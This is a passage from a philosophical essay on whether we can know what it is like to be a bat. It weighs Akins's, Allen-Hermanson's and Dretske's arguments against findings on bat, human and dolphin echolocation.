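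Akins then argues that the bat does not need the operator. The gauges already supply almost exactly what the muscles require, so a few simple rules could replace the operator. One rule might make the bat turn sharply upwards whenever a gauge registered something large looming ahead, which would let the bat avoid trees without representing them.

Bats also seem to discard information as they hunt. Just before the catch, a bat knows precisely how far away its target is but probably knows little else about it. Akins saw no reason why evolution would make the bat save the earlier information and combine it into a perception of a lasting object. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, she thought representing objects takes more than reacting to them. A bat would have to distinguish its own movement from the moth's, keep the moth in mind when it could no longer detect it, and understand that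 another moth just like it was a different one.

She tentatively concluded that the bat's sonar is probably not "an experience of a world of objects and properties", and that the bat may therefore have no point of view. She also conceded that bats "are not genuinely boring", since they adapt their calls to the situation, and mentioned in a note that they have permanent roosts and can find their own young in a crowd. She took no stand on whether it is like anything to be a bat, and said she was disappointed by how little she had learned about its subjective state.

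Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, welcomes the argument and puts its conclusion more strikingly, saying that being a bat might not be like "anything at all". He compares the wingflapper to the workers at Oak Ridge who adjusted the controls of a uranium-enrichment plant during the Second World War without knowing that they were enriching anything. One could tell a similar story about other parts of the bat's cortex, each with its own information. In a person, Dennett thinks, one such story has priority because it is the one the person will tell if asked. A bat can't tell us anything, so he sees no basis except tradition for picking one story as the account of what it is like to be the bat.

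Few people doubt that there is something it is like for a six-month-old baby to have a bath, though she can't tell us about it either. Dennett is more careful about sonar itself, pointing out that people can walk and also be conscious of walking, so information that goes straight to a bat's wings might also reach some higher level.

### From objects to experience

In *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, Allen-Hermanson divides Akins's argument into two steps. The first is that simple control rules explain a bat's behaviour better than representations of objects do. The second is that, if so, the bat is probably not conscious. He rejects the first step but finds the second plausible, because many theories hold that a state is conscious only if its content is widely available for uses such as planning and forming beliefs.

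The second step also seems doubtful. Griffin objected that we feel a sneeze even though it is a reflex. Lee's creature that has only ever felt one dull ache represents no objects, but it has an experience and therefore a point of view in Lee's sense. If Akins is right about objects, a bat's sonar may be less like looking round a room than like noticing a smell of gas, which need not seem to belong to any particular thing, but there would still be something it is like for the bat to perceive by sonar.

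The argument also doesn't establish that a bat has no experiences at all. Bats can see, so a bat might have visual experiences even if its sonar were entirely unconscious. Allen-Hermanson mentions this possibility but doubts it. It would be awkward for Nagel, because there would be something it is like to be a bat but nothing it is like to echolocate.

Scientific opinion has moved away from general doubts about whether bats are conscious. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness must be adaptive* (2024) quotes in full, states that there is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to other mammals. But the declaration does not establish what bats represent by sonar, which is the part of Akins's argument that experiments can test.

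### Evidence about objects

Allen-Hermanson first responds to Akins's point that neurons in a bat's auditory cortex respond only to particular aspects of a sound. Many neurons in human visual cortex respond only to edges or orientations, but we still see whole objects. Later stages of processing can combine simple signals. A bat whose neurons register direction, height and distance already has enough information to locate a moth in three dimensions.

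He also notes that when a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues the rapid calls of the final stage or returns to its approach calls, rather than going back to searching. This suggests that it remembers something is close. Snakes, by contrast, have to restart the whole hunt if their prey gets away, according to Dennett. The bat's behavior is good evidence that it has some memory, though a defender of Akins could add a rule to go back one stage when the target disappears.

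Other findings are harder to explain with a short list of rules. Bats can tell trees with needles from trees with broad leaves by their echoes. Some bats choose prey by how fast it beats its wings, and get better at this with training. When experimenters put an obstacle in a corridor, bats at first changed their calls and flight paths but gradually stopped doing so, presumably because they had learned where the obstacle was.

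In Firzlaff, Schuchmann and colleagues' *Object-Oriented Echo Perception and Cortical Representation in Echolocating Bats* (2007), bats learned to classify virtual objects, which were played-back echoes. Without further training, they classified most larger and smaller versions of these objects with the originals. The researchers also recorded from 109 units in the auditory cortex, 14 of which responded to an object in the same way whatever its size. These units responded best when the echo's length, which depends on an object's depth, and its strength, which depends on surface area, changed together as they would for a real object.

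Akins could add a gauge for shape to the panel. But the more the gauges combine information about a single thing, the harder it is to say how they differ from a representation of that thing.

Some experiments fit the control-panel view better. Danilovich, Shalev and colleagues (2020) varied the width and material of reflectors in *Echolocating bats detect but misperceive a multidimensional incongruent acoustic stimulus*. Large objects in nature usually return strong echoes. When the researchers blocked a corridor with a large wall that returned only a weak echo, bats flew into it. The bats seem to have detected the wall without perceiving it as a wall, as one might expect if two gauges disagreed and no rule covered the case. However, people who walk into glass doors still represent objects, so the collisions don't show that bats fail to do so. Adult bats could also learn the unusual combination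 of size and echo strength, which means their response was not a fixed reflex.

An experiment in Bristol suggests that bats control their speed in a simple way. According to Nautilus, researchers lined eight metres of a woodland path with 8,000 moving panels covered in plastic ivy. Over three nights, 104 wild pipistrelles flew the whole length, and on average they flew faster when the panels moved in the same direction. They were apparently using the flow of echoes to judge their speed. But people also change their walking speed when moving scenery misleads them about their speed, and they can still see objects normally.

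### Across senses and across country

If a bat can recognise by sight what it has learned about by sonar, its sonar must do more than control its flight. *Integrating vision and echolocation for navigation and perception in bats* (2019) reports a similar ability in Egyptian fruit bats, which could classify objects by echolocation and translate information from the echoes into a visual representation. The children who gained sight late could not do as much at first, but the bats had used both senses all their lives and could have learned the connection.

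The same study also gives Akins some support. When the bats had to learn an object's three-dimensional shape, they used only vision, even when echoes were available. In total darkness they could not tell a triangle from a cylinder. Their sonar gives them information they can use in vision, but it may give them much less information about shape than their eyes do. Egyptian fruit bats rely on vision more than most echolocating bats, so neither result necessarily holds for the insect-eaters Akins had in mind.

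Allen-Hermanson thinks she underestimated the eyesight of insect-eaters as well. Early experimenters may have accidentally dazzled the bats with ordinary room light. In dim light, partly deafened little brown bats can avoid strings 2 mm thick by sight. Boonman, Bar-On and colleagues (2013), in *It's not black or white*, compared vision and sonar in two echolocating species and found that sonar was better for detecting small insects but vision was better for distant parts of the landscape.

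One of those species, Kuhl's pipistrelle, weighs six grams. For *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats* (2024), Goldshtein, Chen and colleagues caught wild pipistrelles, released them elsewhere and tracked them home. They interfered with the bats' sight, smell and magnetic sense to find out which senses the bats needed. The bats could work out where they were and navigate several kilometres using echolocation alone. SciTechDaily reports that the bats could not sense their roost from the release point. They meandered at first, probably to gather information about their surroundings, and then flew directly home.

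This is the strongest evidence against the picture of the bat as a set of short control loops. Eight years earlier, *Place recognition using batlike sonar* had noted that animals can navigate without a map and that nobody had yet shown experimentally that bats use one. Responding only to current echoes would not get a bat to a roost that returns none. The bat has to retain something about a place it is not perceiving, which is close to one of Akins's own conditions for representing objects.

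But *Place recognition using batlike sonar* proposes that a bat could store the overall pattern of echoes at each place as a template and join the templates into a map. Such a bat could recognise a clearing without representing the trees or any other objects around it. Allen-Hermanson also acknowledges that a robot can navigate by GPS, so using a map does not prove that an animal has experience.

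Bats can also be slow to update what they remember. In *Spatiotemporal patterning of acoustic gaze in echolocating bats navigating gaps in clutter* (2021), Tuninetti, Ming and colleagues had four big brown bats fly through narrow corridors with sharp turns. The bats slowed down before a turn and aimed their sonar to one side to look for the way through. All four mastered the right turn, but two kept failing the left one, apparently because they did not revise the map they had learned.

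*Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing* describes a similar mistake by Egyptian fruit bats. The bats first learned the position of a perch in the light. When the researchers moved it 15 cm and tested the bats in the dark, the bats landed on it in only half the trials and aimed their sonar at its new position in only 5 per cent. Such errors are hard to explain unless the bats remembered where the perch had been.

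Akins was therefore probably wrong if she meant that bats retain nothing from one echo to the next. There is better evidence that bats remember places than that they represent a moth as a particular object, distinct from another moth just like it. Few experiments try to test whether bats distinguish moths in this way, and it is not obvious why a hungry bat would need to.

### Ruling out a description

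Akins's method does not depend on her conclusion about bats. She looks for *negative constraints*, which are limits on what an animal's nervous system can detect and therefore on what its experience can be like. For example, monkeys do not detect infrared light, so their visual experience cannot vary with the amount of infrared in a scene. She also looks for positive findings, such as an animal's ability to tell red from green, which means its experiences of the two colors probably differ.

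Allen-Hermanson thinks Nagel could accept all of this. Nagel never denied that science can study what information an animal's senses provide, and such findings add detail to what he called our schematic conception of the bat. They are also a modest version of the objective phenomenology he proposed, since anyone, including someone born blind, can understand that monkeys don't detect infrared.

The same method can correct the mistaken idea that each call gives a bat a detailed view of its surroundings, like a flash photograph. This is very unlikely, because experiments show that bats are bad at separating echoes that arrive together. Dawkins could still be right that bats build up a model over many calls.

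These constraints mostly rule out differences in experience, not qualities. A sense that does not detect infrared could still have qualities that no human has had, produced by something other than infrared. Churchland argued that tired cells can produce a blue that no ordinary surface produces. So we can be confident that sonar does not show a bat a moth's colour, but that does not mean echoes never give a bat anything like a sensation of colour.

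Dennett is more optimistic. He thinks that studying what information an animal has brings us closer to understanding its experience, and he challenges Nagel to name any interesting subjective fact that such study will not eventually reveal. But Nagel holds that some facts about bats cannot be expressed in any human language. If Nagel is right, he could not give an example, so his failure to give one is not much evidence against him. His position is still uncomfortable, because he must defend the existence of facts he can never specify.

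In *A bat without qualities?* (1993), Akins considers the intuition that science might reveal the structure of an experience but leave out its "tone or shading". She doubts that we can separate the two. She asks us to imagine how a messy office looks and then take away everything the experience represents, including the papers, their shapes and colours. We have no idea how to do this while keeping the look.

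Allen-Hermanson agrees that we cannot imagine the look of the office without its content, but denies that this lets us work out the look from the content. This seems right. Nobody can imagine a note with no loudness, yet we cannot work out a note's pitch from how loud it is.

Ruling things out can sometimes tell someone exactly what they want to know. If a friend draws a playing card and names the fifty-one cards it is not, you know which one she has, because you know every card in the pack. We are often in a similar position with structure. We can list the numbers of dimensions that sonar might have, and each experiment that excludes one adds to our knowledge of its structure.

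We have no complete list of the qualities an experience can have. If scientists ruled out every experience that a human being can imagine, we would know that sonar was none of them, which is roughly what Nagel assumed at the start. We would still have neither identifying nor imaginative knowledge of what it was. Elimination would help us far more if sonar were like some experience people already have.

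## Whether bat sonar is a form of hearing

Allen-Hermanson ends *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* by suggesting that bat sonar is "really just a form of audition", and so is like an experience people already have. A bat makes a sound and hears the echoes, as people do when they shout across a valley. We may not know exactly what an echo is like for a bat, but he considers this no more mysterious than what it is like for a dog to see. Presumably that is like seeing something, and few people think they could never understand it.

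If Allen-Hermanson is right, Nagel was wrong that sonar works like no human sense. We could also describe a bat's experience by starting from sounds we know, which would answer the objection that a foreign sense has nothing in common with ours. Allen-Hermanson admits that this reply does not work for senses people lack. Some fish, for example, produce an electric field and detect other animals by changes in it.

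But we can't always imagine an experience that belongs to a familiar sense. The woman who could pick out a mixed orange light from two pure ones was seeing, and if her colours have an extra dimension, the rest of us can't imagine them. A dog's sight is an easy case partly because dogs see fewer colours than we do, so we can get near it by leaving some colours out. Bats get far more from echoes than we do. The reply works only if a bat's hearing is close enough to ours that we could imagine it by extending our own.

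### Four ways to classify a sense

*Taxonomising the Senses* (Macpherson, 2011) describes four main criteria philosophers have used to distinguish the senses: what the animal perceives with them, what it is like to use them, the physical stimulus and the organ. The four criteria agree on ordinary human sight and hearing, but not on sonar.

Bat sonar seems to be a form of hearing because the stimulus is a pressure wave and the organ is an ear. But people can't hear most of the frequencies involved, and a bat's brain extracts much more from them than ours could. Sonar also seems like sight, because the bat detects solid objects at a distance, though not their colours. But the bat may perceive only the echoes and then judge where the objects are. Nobody knows what sonar is like for a bat, so we can't use the experience to classify it. Macpherson thinks that even if we knew all the relevant facts,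 sonar would be like hearing in some respects, like sight in others and like neither in the rest.

Allen-Hermanson could reply that detecting sound with an ear just is hearing. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't settle what the experience is like. Macpherson describes a device that turns a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrating pins on a blind person's skin. Users notice the pins at first, but with practice they notice objects that seem to be out in front of them. Their reports suggest that the experience has become somewhat like seeing, even though the pins still press on their skin. A bat's ears might likewise give it an experience quite unlike the ones our ears give us.

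The position of an organ can also be misleading. The semicircular canals, which lie beside the cochlea in the inner ear, are organs of balance, but Keeley (2013) recounts in *Nonhuman Animal Senses* that scientists once thought they were for hearing noise. In the 1820s, the physiologist Pierre Flourens damaged these canals in pigeons and rabbits and saw that the animals moved abnormally. He still preferred to believe that they were suffering from painful sounds.

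Macpherson advises us to treat the four criteria as dimensions of a space of possible senses and give each sense a place in it, instead of asking which familiar sense sonar is. Human sight would be close to the sight of bees, whose eyes detect ultraviolet light that ours don't, and farther from sonar. She thinks that once we have placed a sense in this space, there is nothing more to say about which kind of sense it is.

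Classifying senses along four dimensions is sensible, but it can't answer Nagel's question. One of the dimensions is what it is like to use the sense, and nobody can place sonar on it without already knowing what sonar is like. Macpherson thinks the stimulus and the organ probably help determine what using a sense is like, so they are some evidence, but it is unclear how much they determine.

### People who use echoes

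Allen-Hermanson's own evidence is that some people echolocate expertly and have auditory experiences when they do, though he admits these experiences are odd. In *Human Echolocation*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Michael Gordon describe blind people who find their way through unfamiliar places by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane. Daniel Kish, who now teaches other blind people to get around, used echoes as a boy to ride a bicycle, play tag and climb trees.

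Sighted people can quickly learn to echolocate a little. In 1944, Michael Supa and his colleagues asked blind and blindfolded people to walk towards a large board, say when they first detected it, and get as close as they could without touching it. The blind participants detected it from several feet away and stopped within a few inches. After about thirty trials, the sighted participants were about as accurate. The experimenters made everyone take off their shoes, then gave them earplugs, and finally played noise into their ears. Performance got worse at each stage, and with the noise playing, everyone walked into the board every time.

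Lawrence Rosenblum and his colleagues stood blindfolded people three to twelve feet from a wall, let them listen to their own voices, and then removed the wall and asked them to walk to where it had been. Even people who had stood still while listening could somewhat distinguish distances three feet apart. In another experiment, Steven Hausfeld and his colleagues held objects 25 cm from people's faces. After brief training, people did better than chance at telling apart shapes (circles, squares and triangles) and some materials (including carpet, fabric, wood and plexiglass).

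Loudness alone doesn't explain these abilities. Rosenblum and Ryan Robart had people identify shapes by the noise from loudspeakers directly behind the shapes. The noise was almost equally loud at the listener's head for every shape, but people still did better than chance. Schwitzgebel tried the task himself and got nine out of ten right.

That experiment is not very close to what a bat does, because the listeners heard how a shape blocked sound from behind it, not the echo it returned. Schwitzgebel and Gordon count both as echolocation, whereas older definitions covered only echoes of sounds the animal makes itself. People may also avoid walls differently from bats. Daniel Ashmead and Robert Wall suggest that the most important cue is a build-up of low-pitched sound near the wall, in which case someone who stops just short of a wall may not be timing an echo.

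Nagel's premise is false as he stated it, because people can also find silent objects by listening to reflected sound. He could still say, correctly, that bats do this much better and partly by other means. Most of the bats that researchers have tested can detect differences of a centimetre or two, not three feet. But this makes the bat's sense related to ours but more refined, so the premise no longer gives us a reason to think its experience is wholly unlike anything we can imagine. Nagel's reply to Ristau makes a claim that is easier to defend, that biological differences limit how *fully* we can know a bat's experience.

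In his note on blind people's sonar, Nagel wrote as if he did not know what even human sonar was like. Schwitzgebel and Gordon's view implies that he had used a crude form of it all his life.

### Feeling a wall with one's face

Schwitzgebel and Gordon argue that everyone hears silent objects to some extent, all the time. A voice sounds different in a shower and in a concert hall, and anyone singing in a shower would notice if the walls silently vanished. The Wenger Corporation makes a room for musicians that can imitate the acoustics of other spaces. When it imitates a much bigger space, people who walk in typically glance up to check whether the ceiling is unusually high. They seem to have been comparing what they hear with what they see, though nobody asked them to listen for anything.

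Most people deny that they can hear the size, distance or shape of a silent object. At conference dinners, Schwitzgebel has asked philosophers to close their eyes and detect each other's hands by sound. They usually can, and giggle with surprise. He and Gordon conclude that people are wrong about their experience as well as their abilities, because there is something it is like to hear that a hand is near, and people had been having such experiences without realising it.

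Blind people have made similar mistakes. One of Supa's two blind participants was sure that he detected obstacles by sensations in his forehead and that sound only distracted him. He changed his mind after a long series of experiments and several collisions. His original belief was once so common that people called the ability "facial vision". But blind people detect obstacles very well with a cloth over their face, as long as their ears are uncovered, and do badly when their ears are blocked, even with their face bare.

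Supa's participant was clearly wrong about how he detected the board, but less clearly wrong about what it felt like. H. Ono and colleagues found in 1986 that many people, blind and sighted, still report pressure on the face after they learn that they are using their ears, and they may really feel it. Schwitzgebel and Gordon once thought this unlikely, but Gordon now believes he sometimes feels such pressure himself. They suspect that the feeling of pressure usually accompanies an experience of sound rather than replacing it.

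Schwitzgebel and Gordon reject a possible objection that people know their experience and only lack a name for it, just as someone who has never heard of overtones can still hear that a flute sounds different from a trumpet. They answer that this person would not be surprised to learn that he can hear the difference, whereas people *are* surprised that they can hear a hand.

Perhaps we hear only the things that make sounds and work out the rest. Throwing a blanket over a talking colleague's head changes how his voice sounds, but it seems odd to say that we hear the blanket. Schwitzgebel and Gordon reply that we see objects that merely reflect light, so we could also hear objects that merely reflect sound. They also doubt that objects divide sharply into those that make sound and those that reflect it, since a steel bookcase rings briefly after someone claps.

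These replies show only that we could hear silent objects. Near the end of the chapter, Schwitzgebel admits he is not sure that we do. He could tell the square from the triangle in the laboratory, but he doubts that squareness sounded like anything to him. Rosenthal's theory allows for this, since he thinks someone could perceive a shape by ear without being conscious of perceiving it.

This makes Allen-Hermanson's argument less secure, because he uses people who echolocate as evidence that sonar is like hearing, and they don't agree that it is. Kells interviewed eight blind people about how they detect silent objects, and concluded that they have a distinct sensation that something is there or that a space is open or closed, rather than hearing a sound or feeling pressure on the face. If careful people can disagree this much about an experience they have every day, we can't rely on their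 reports to tell us which human sense a bat's sonar resembles. Lee has a similar problem, because he thinks we can discover some of the structure of experience by introspection. Introspection may show us that orange is close to red, but fail for something as faint as the sound of a nearby wall.

### Looking for the answer in the brain

Researchers can also compare how brains process echoes, without anyone having to describe an experience. Their conclusions about whether echolocation is a form of hearing differ between bats, humans and dolphins.

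Simmons, whose bats noticed tiny jumps in an echo's delay, argued in a 2024 commentary that bats represent their surroundings in an "intrinsically auditory" way. Sonar equipment usually displays echoes as a picture on a screen. Simmons thinks a bat's brain keeps the timing of its neural responses to calls and echoes, rather than converting them entirely into a spatial display, and that this timing directly affects what the bat perceives.

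This is evidence against Dawkins's idea that bats in effect see with sound, and supports Allen-Hermanson's view. But a bat's brain could use timing throughout and still produce an experience unlike our hearing. Most of us get only a vague impression of silent objects from sound, whereas a bat can use sound to catch a moth.

The evidence from humans suggests that echolocation is closer to sight. Scientific American's *For Dolphins, Echolocation May Be More like ‘Touching’ Than ‘Seeing’* reports that people who learn to echolocate process echoes primarily in the visual cortex. "Primarily" may be too strong, because the sound has to pass through the auditory system first. Using the visual cortex also doesn't mean that echoes look like anything to these people. In people who have been blind for a long time, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, and we don't conclude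 from this that the dots must look like something to them.

The dolphin evidence comes from Flem, Berns and colleagues (2025), in *Lateralized cerebellar connectivity differentiates auditory pathways in echolocating and non-echolocating whales*. They scanned the preserved brains of three dolphins of different species and of a sei whale, a relative that does not echolocate. Water diffuses more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so a scanner can trace the fibres even in a dead brain. They traced pathways from the inferior colliculi, two relay stations that nearly all sound information passes through on its way up from the ears. They estimated each pathway's strength by counting the computer-generated paths that followed it and dividing by the volume of the brain.

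| Animal | To the cortex on the same side (both sides added) | To the left cerebellum | To the right cerebellum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common dolphin | 1,007 | 212 | 811 |
| Pantropical spotted dolphin | 700 | 145 | 281 |
| Atlantic white-sided dolphin | 439 | 80 | 212 |
| Sei whale | 2,899 | 93 | 5 |

The sei whale, which has no sonar, had by far the strongest pathways to the cortex, although one might expect them to be stronger in an animal with sonar. The dolphins had much stronger pathways to the right side of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that combines information from the senses with plans for movement. Dolphins make their clicks mainly with the right one of a pair of structures in the nose. The right cerebellum works with the left half of the cortex, which probably controls the right side of the nose. Flem and colleagues therefore suggest that the pathway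 helps dolphins adjust their clicks and movements very quickly as echoes arrive.

The comparison with touch appears in *Groundbreaking research sheds light on how whales and dolphins use sound* (2025), a press release from Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, where co-author Peter Tyack works. The paper's abstract and conclusion do not use the word "touch". Tyack compares a dolphin to someone groping for a light switch in a dark room. A dolphin has to aim a click to hear anything, just as the person has to move her hand to feel anything. The dolphin's beam is also narrow, so it has to sense its surroundings piece by piece, whereas we take in a whole scene at a glance.

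The comparison with touch helps describe how dolphins use sonar, and someone born blind could follow it more easily than a comparison with sight. The brain scans do much less to support it. Flem and colleagues did not trace any touch pathways, so they could not compare them with sonar's. We also use the cerebellum when we move our eyes, so a tight link between sensing and moving is not unique to touch. The study included only one whale, whose brain had been in formalin for decades, and scans of dead tissue show which regions are connected but not how the animal used those connections. Lori Marino, a neuroscientist who was not an author, warned Scientific American that other animals may do things for which there is "no model in our sensory system".

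In *Dolphin Phenomenology*, McGinn suggests that dolphins hear the echoes and that these call up visual images, just as we might picture a car when we hear one. He concludes that we know roughly what it is like to be a dolphin. If he is right, we could imagine sonar just by recombining experiences we have already had. But his main source is a television documentary, and his example from it, dolphins finding fish under the sand, doesn't require the dolphins to picture the fish. In the 1970s and 1980s, Russian scientists reported activity in the visual cortex of dolphins and porpoises that were listening to sounds, but the newer scans showed nothing unusual there.

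### Which resemblance counts

The three verdicts concern different species, so they could all be correct. But much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to compare. Flem and colleagues also found a pathway from the colliculi through the thalamus to the temporal lobe, where most land mammals process sound, in all four animals. Someone who looked only at that pathway would conclude that dolphins hear with their sonar. Bats have larger cerebellums for their size than related animals that don't echolocate, and some cells there help them predict where a target is going. If the cerebellum's involvement makes a dolphin's sonar like touch, it should do the same for a bat's, even though Simmons calls the bat's representations auditory.

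Pit vipers raise the same difficulty. They detect infrared radiation with pits below their eyes, so it counts as a separate sense if we classify senses by organ. But Macpherson notes that the snake's brain partly overlays its infrared map on its visual one, and that some of its neurons respond only when both kinds of signal arrive. Someone who classifies senses by how the brain processes signals could reasonably call infrared detection a kind of sight.

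Gordon suspects that "Is bat sonar a form of hearing?" is a bad question. He doubts that we can separate an animal's experience into distinct senses, and thinks an experience depends more on what the animal perceives than on whether light or sound carried the information. But people can usually tell whether they are seeing a cube or feeling one, so how we perceive something seems to make at least some difference to what the experience is like.

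To decide whether a bat's experience of sonar is like hearing, sight or touch, researchers would need to know which features of a brain make an experience like a sound rather than a sight or a touch. They would have to learn this from people, because only people can describe what their experiences are like. Such descriptions are probably good enough for ordinary sights and sounds. But human echolocation is the closest case to the bat's, and people who echolocate disagree about whether they hear a wall or feel it on their face.

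## Whether knowing what a sense reports is enough

People who echolocate may disagree about whether they hear a wall or feel it on their face, but they agree that they have detected a wall. Some philosophers think we should start from what is detected. To understand what sonar is like for a bat, they think, we need to know what the bat learns from it about walls and moths, and it doesn't matter which human sense it resembles. Sundström's reply to Nagel used a similar premise, that what an experience is *of* determines what it is like. He claimed only that this was somewhat plausible, but the theory called *representationalism* offers reasons to believe it.

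### Dretske's parasite

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), the philosopher Fred Dretske imagines a parasite that attaches to a host only if the host's surface is almost exactly 18°C. When it attaches, the host seems to it to be at 18°C, so anyone who knows what it is for something to be at 18°C knows how the host seems to the parasite. "All you have to know is what temperature is," he writes (quoted in McIntyre's *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, 1999). Dretske thinks that to find out what the parasite's experience is like, we should look at the host, not inside the parasite.

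Dretske makes the same claim about the dogfish, a small shark that senses electric fields. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, explains that Dretske borrows Mary for this example and argues that if she knows all about electric fields, she knows the quality of the dogfish's experience of them. Dretske compares her to someone whose friend calls from the next room that he is looking at something blue. The listener knows which colour her friend is seeing, even if nothing in her own room is blue. But the listener has presumably seen blue before, while Mary has never sensed an electric field.

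According to the theory behind these examples, the quality of an experience is the property that the experience represents things as having. Dretske argues in *Experience as Representation* that when you see an orange pumpkin, the orange you are aware of is a property of the pumpkin, not of anything in your head. Rosenthal holds instead that a mental quality is a property of the perception.

Dretske holds that something represents a property if its function is to indicate that property. A long run of thermometer readings below freezing may indicate that sweater sales will rise, but a thermometer represents only temperature, because that is what people make it to indicate. The senses get their functions from evolution. Since functions depend on history, Dretske accepts that two physically identical animals with different histories could have different experiences.

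The theory also explains why we can't discover how a moth seems to a bat by looking at the bat's brain. Someone who can't read Chinese could examine every character in a Chinese book and still not know whether the story was about pumpkins. Nagel thought we could understand the bat's experience only from the bat's point of view. If Dretske is right, anyone could in principle understand it by working out what the bat's senses evolved to indicate, much as anyone could learn to read Chinese.

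It can be difficult to know what a sense reports, even in the parasite's case. Our idea of 18°C places it between 17°C and 19°C, but the parasite treats 10°C and 30°C alike. Rosenthal thinks that qualities represent things by their positions in a space of qualities, and he would presumably say that the parasite's space has very few positions. Perhaps its sense represents only that this is a good place to attach.

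### What sonar tells the bat

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed in 1968 that to perceive something is to acquire beliefs about one's surroundings without reasoning. Sometimes we don't believe our eyes, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. Armstrong thought that in such cases we would have acquired the belief if we had not already believed something else. *In Defence of David Armstrong's Materialist Theory of Perception* (Goldstick 2021) calls this an inclination to believe.

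Goldstick applies the theory to Nagel's bat. Through sonar, the bat learns the shape, size, direction and distance of nearby surfaces without conscious thought. Goldstick says that if we know what the bat learns this way and the physiology involved, we know all there is to know about the character of its experience. He asks what grounds anyone has for thinking there is more to it.

He also compares seeing a scene, hallucinating it and merely picturing it. We are more likely to confuse seeing with hallucinating than to confuse either with picturing. Goldstick concludes that this is because seeing and hallucinating incline us to believe that the scene is there, and picturing doesn't. Vividness can't be the reason, because we also see things dimly in fog, and choice can't be either, because people sometimes can't help picturing what they fear. Goldstick may well be right, but his conclusion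 doesn't help much with sonar, because a bat could be inclined to believe that there is a tree ahead whether it used its eyes or its ears.

Goldstick treats colours differently from shapes. He thinks "red" is just the name of a colour, as "water" is the name of a liquid, and that the name conveys almost nothing about the colour. Sighted people can recognise red, imagine it and say what it resembles, but they don't know what the experience of seeing red is like in itself and would have to study the brain to find out. Mary has already studied it, so in her black-and-white room she knows more about this than most people who see red every day.

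That result is strange and seems to concern a different question, because people who wonder what red looks like to someone else are not usually wondering about neurons.

It also makes the bat's case harder, because sonar may present a bat with something like colours. Goldstick could say that a bat that can tell finer beads from coarser ones learns how big the bumps are. But the two coatings may simply seem different to the bat, as red and orange do to us, without the bumps seeming to differ in size. His account of shapes would not cover this difference, so he would have to treat it as he treats colour and say that the bat doesn't know what its own experience is like either.

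Colours also lead Goldstick to amend Armstrong's theory. Suppose that when Mary leaves her room, she sees only a uniform expanse of red and comes to believe that she is looking at a plain coloured wall. She would have believed the same of an equally bright and vivid green wall, but seeing it would surely have been a different experience. Goldstick replies that the two experiences would lead to different beliefs later, when she saw poppies and grass and compared them with the wall.

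This brings him close to the structuralists, since the difference between Mary's two possible experiences now depends on which other colours she would find similar to the wall. So he also faces the problem of the inverted spectrum. He suggests that someone whose colours were inverted overnight might eventually find that everything seemed as it had before, as people do after wearing glasses that turn the world upside down. That may be so, but she might instead just get used to the new colours.

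### One property, two senses

Sight and touch both represent a die as a cube, but seeing the die is very different from feeling it, so the property that a sense reports does not seem to determine the quality of the experience. Ned Block made a similar objection about location, pointing out that seeing something overhead is different from hearing it there.

Representationalists reply that each sense also reports other things. Dretske and Michael Tye point out that when we hear something overhead, we also hear how loud it is. Goldstick says that sight gives us a lot of information about colour along with shape, whereas touch gives us information about heat and hardness.

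Goldstick also thinks that we get the same information about shape from sight and touch. His evidence is the case of S.B., who had been blind since infancy and received new corneas at fifty-two. S.B. had learned capital letters by touch, from wooden blocks. Once his sight cleared, he could read capitals immediately, but he took a long time to learn lower-case letters, which nobody had taught him at the school for the blind.

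The five children who gained sight late could not match what they saw with what they had felt, so the evidence is mixed. Goldstick notes that the researchers tested them within 48 hours of surgery, when so many new sensations may have confused them. Even if S.B.'s case is better evidence, his success may show only that a seen S and a felt S have the same structure. He could have recognised the letter by its two opposite curves, however different the two experiences were in other ways.

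Dretske has another reply in case someone finds a property that two senses can each present without presenting any other property. He suggests that an experience may also represent the channel through which the information arrived. If you follow a flying bird with your eyes, its image stays at about the same place on your retina, but you still see the bird move. Your visual system must therefore use information about the movement of your eyes. Dretske thinks it might also represent that something is seen rather than felt, though he admits this may be far-fetched.

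These replies protect the theory but weaken its conclusions about bats. If the experience of a cube depends on what else a sense reports, we can't learn what sonar is like just by knowing that it reports shapes, sizes and directions. We would also need to know everything else it reports along with them. Researchers can discover some of this, such as how loud an echo is. But if a bat's experience also represents that the information came by sonar, it is hard to see how we could understand that part without already knowing what sonar is like.

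The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) describes a harder case from the philosopher Joseph Levine. He imagines creatures with one eye on each side of a head that can't turn, all born with lenses that invert colours in one eye relative to the other. A berry might look red to a creature's left eye and green to its right, although the berry's surface has only one relevant physical property. Neither eye seems to be misrepresenting the berry, since both are normal for the species.

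One possible reply is that the two eyes represent different colours, because the same surface can be different colours for different visual systems. But the encyclopedia adds that "we do not know what those colors are". If that is right about these creatures, a complete physical description of a moth may not tell us which properties a bat's sonar represents the moth as having.

### Misperception

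Suppose the parasite misperceives a host at 25°C as being at 18°C and attaches to it. Its experience could be just like its experience of a suitable host, even though this host is not at 18°C and perhaps nothing else nearby is either. It is then unclear where the quality of the experience is.

Bailey (2018), in *What is it Like to See a Bat?*, argues that misperception leaves Dretske with two bad options. Dretske can say that accurate perception involves qualities, in his sense, but misperception does not, or he can admit that these qualities have nothing to do with how mental life feels.

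Dretske would reject both. A broken speedometer can represent a car as going 100 miles an hour when nothing is going that fast. Similarly, someone who hallucinates a pink rat is aware of the properties of being pink and rat-shaped, even though nothing in the room or in her brain has them. On this view, the parasite's experience has the same quality in both cases because it represents the same property, whether or not the host has it.

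This is a reasonable answer to Bailey, but Aydede (2023), in *What Constitutes Phenomenal Character?*, argues that it has a problem. He imagines a woman looking at a blue ball. After five seconds God removes the ball but keeps her brain going as if it were still there. God then replaces it with an identical ball, removes that one too, and returns the original. She notices no change. Since her experience stays the same throughout, the blueness of a particular ball can't be part of what makes it the experience it is. Aydede argues that the experience has its character because it *represents* blue, which is a property of the experience and not of any ball.

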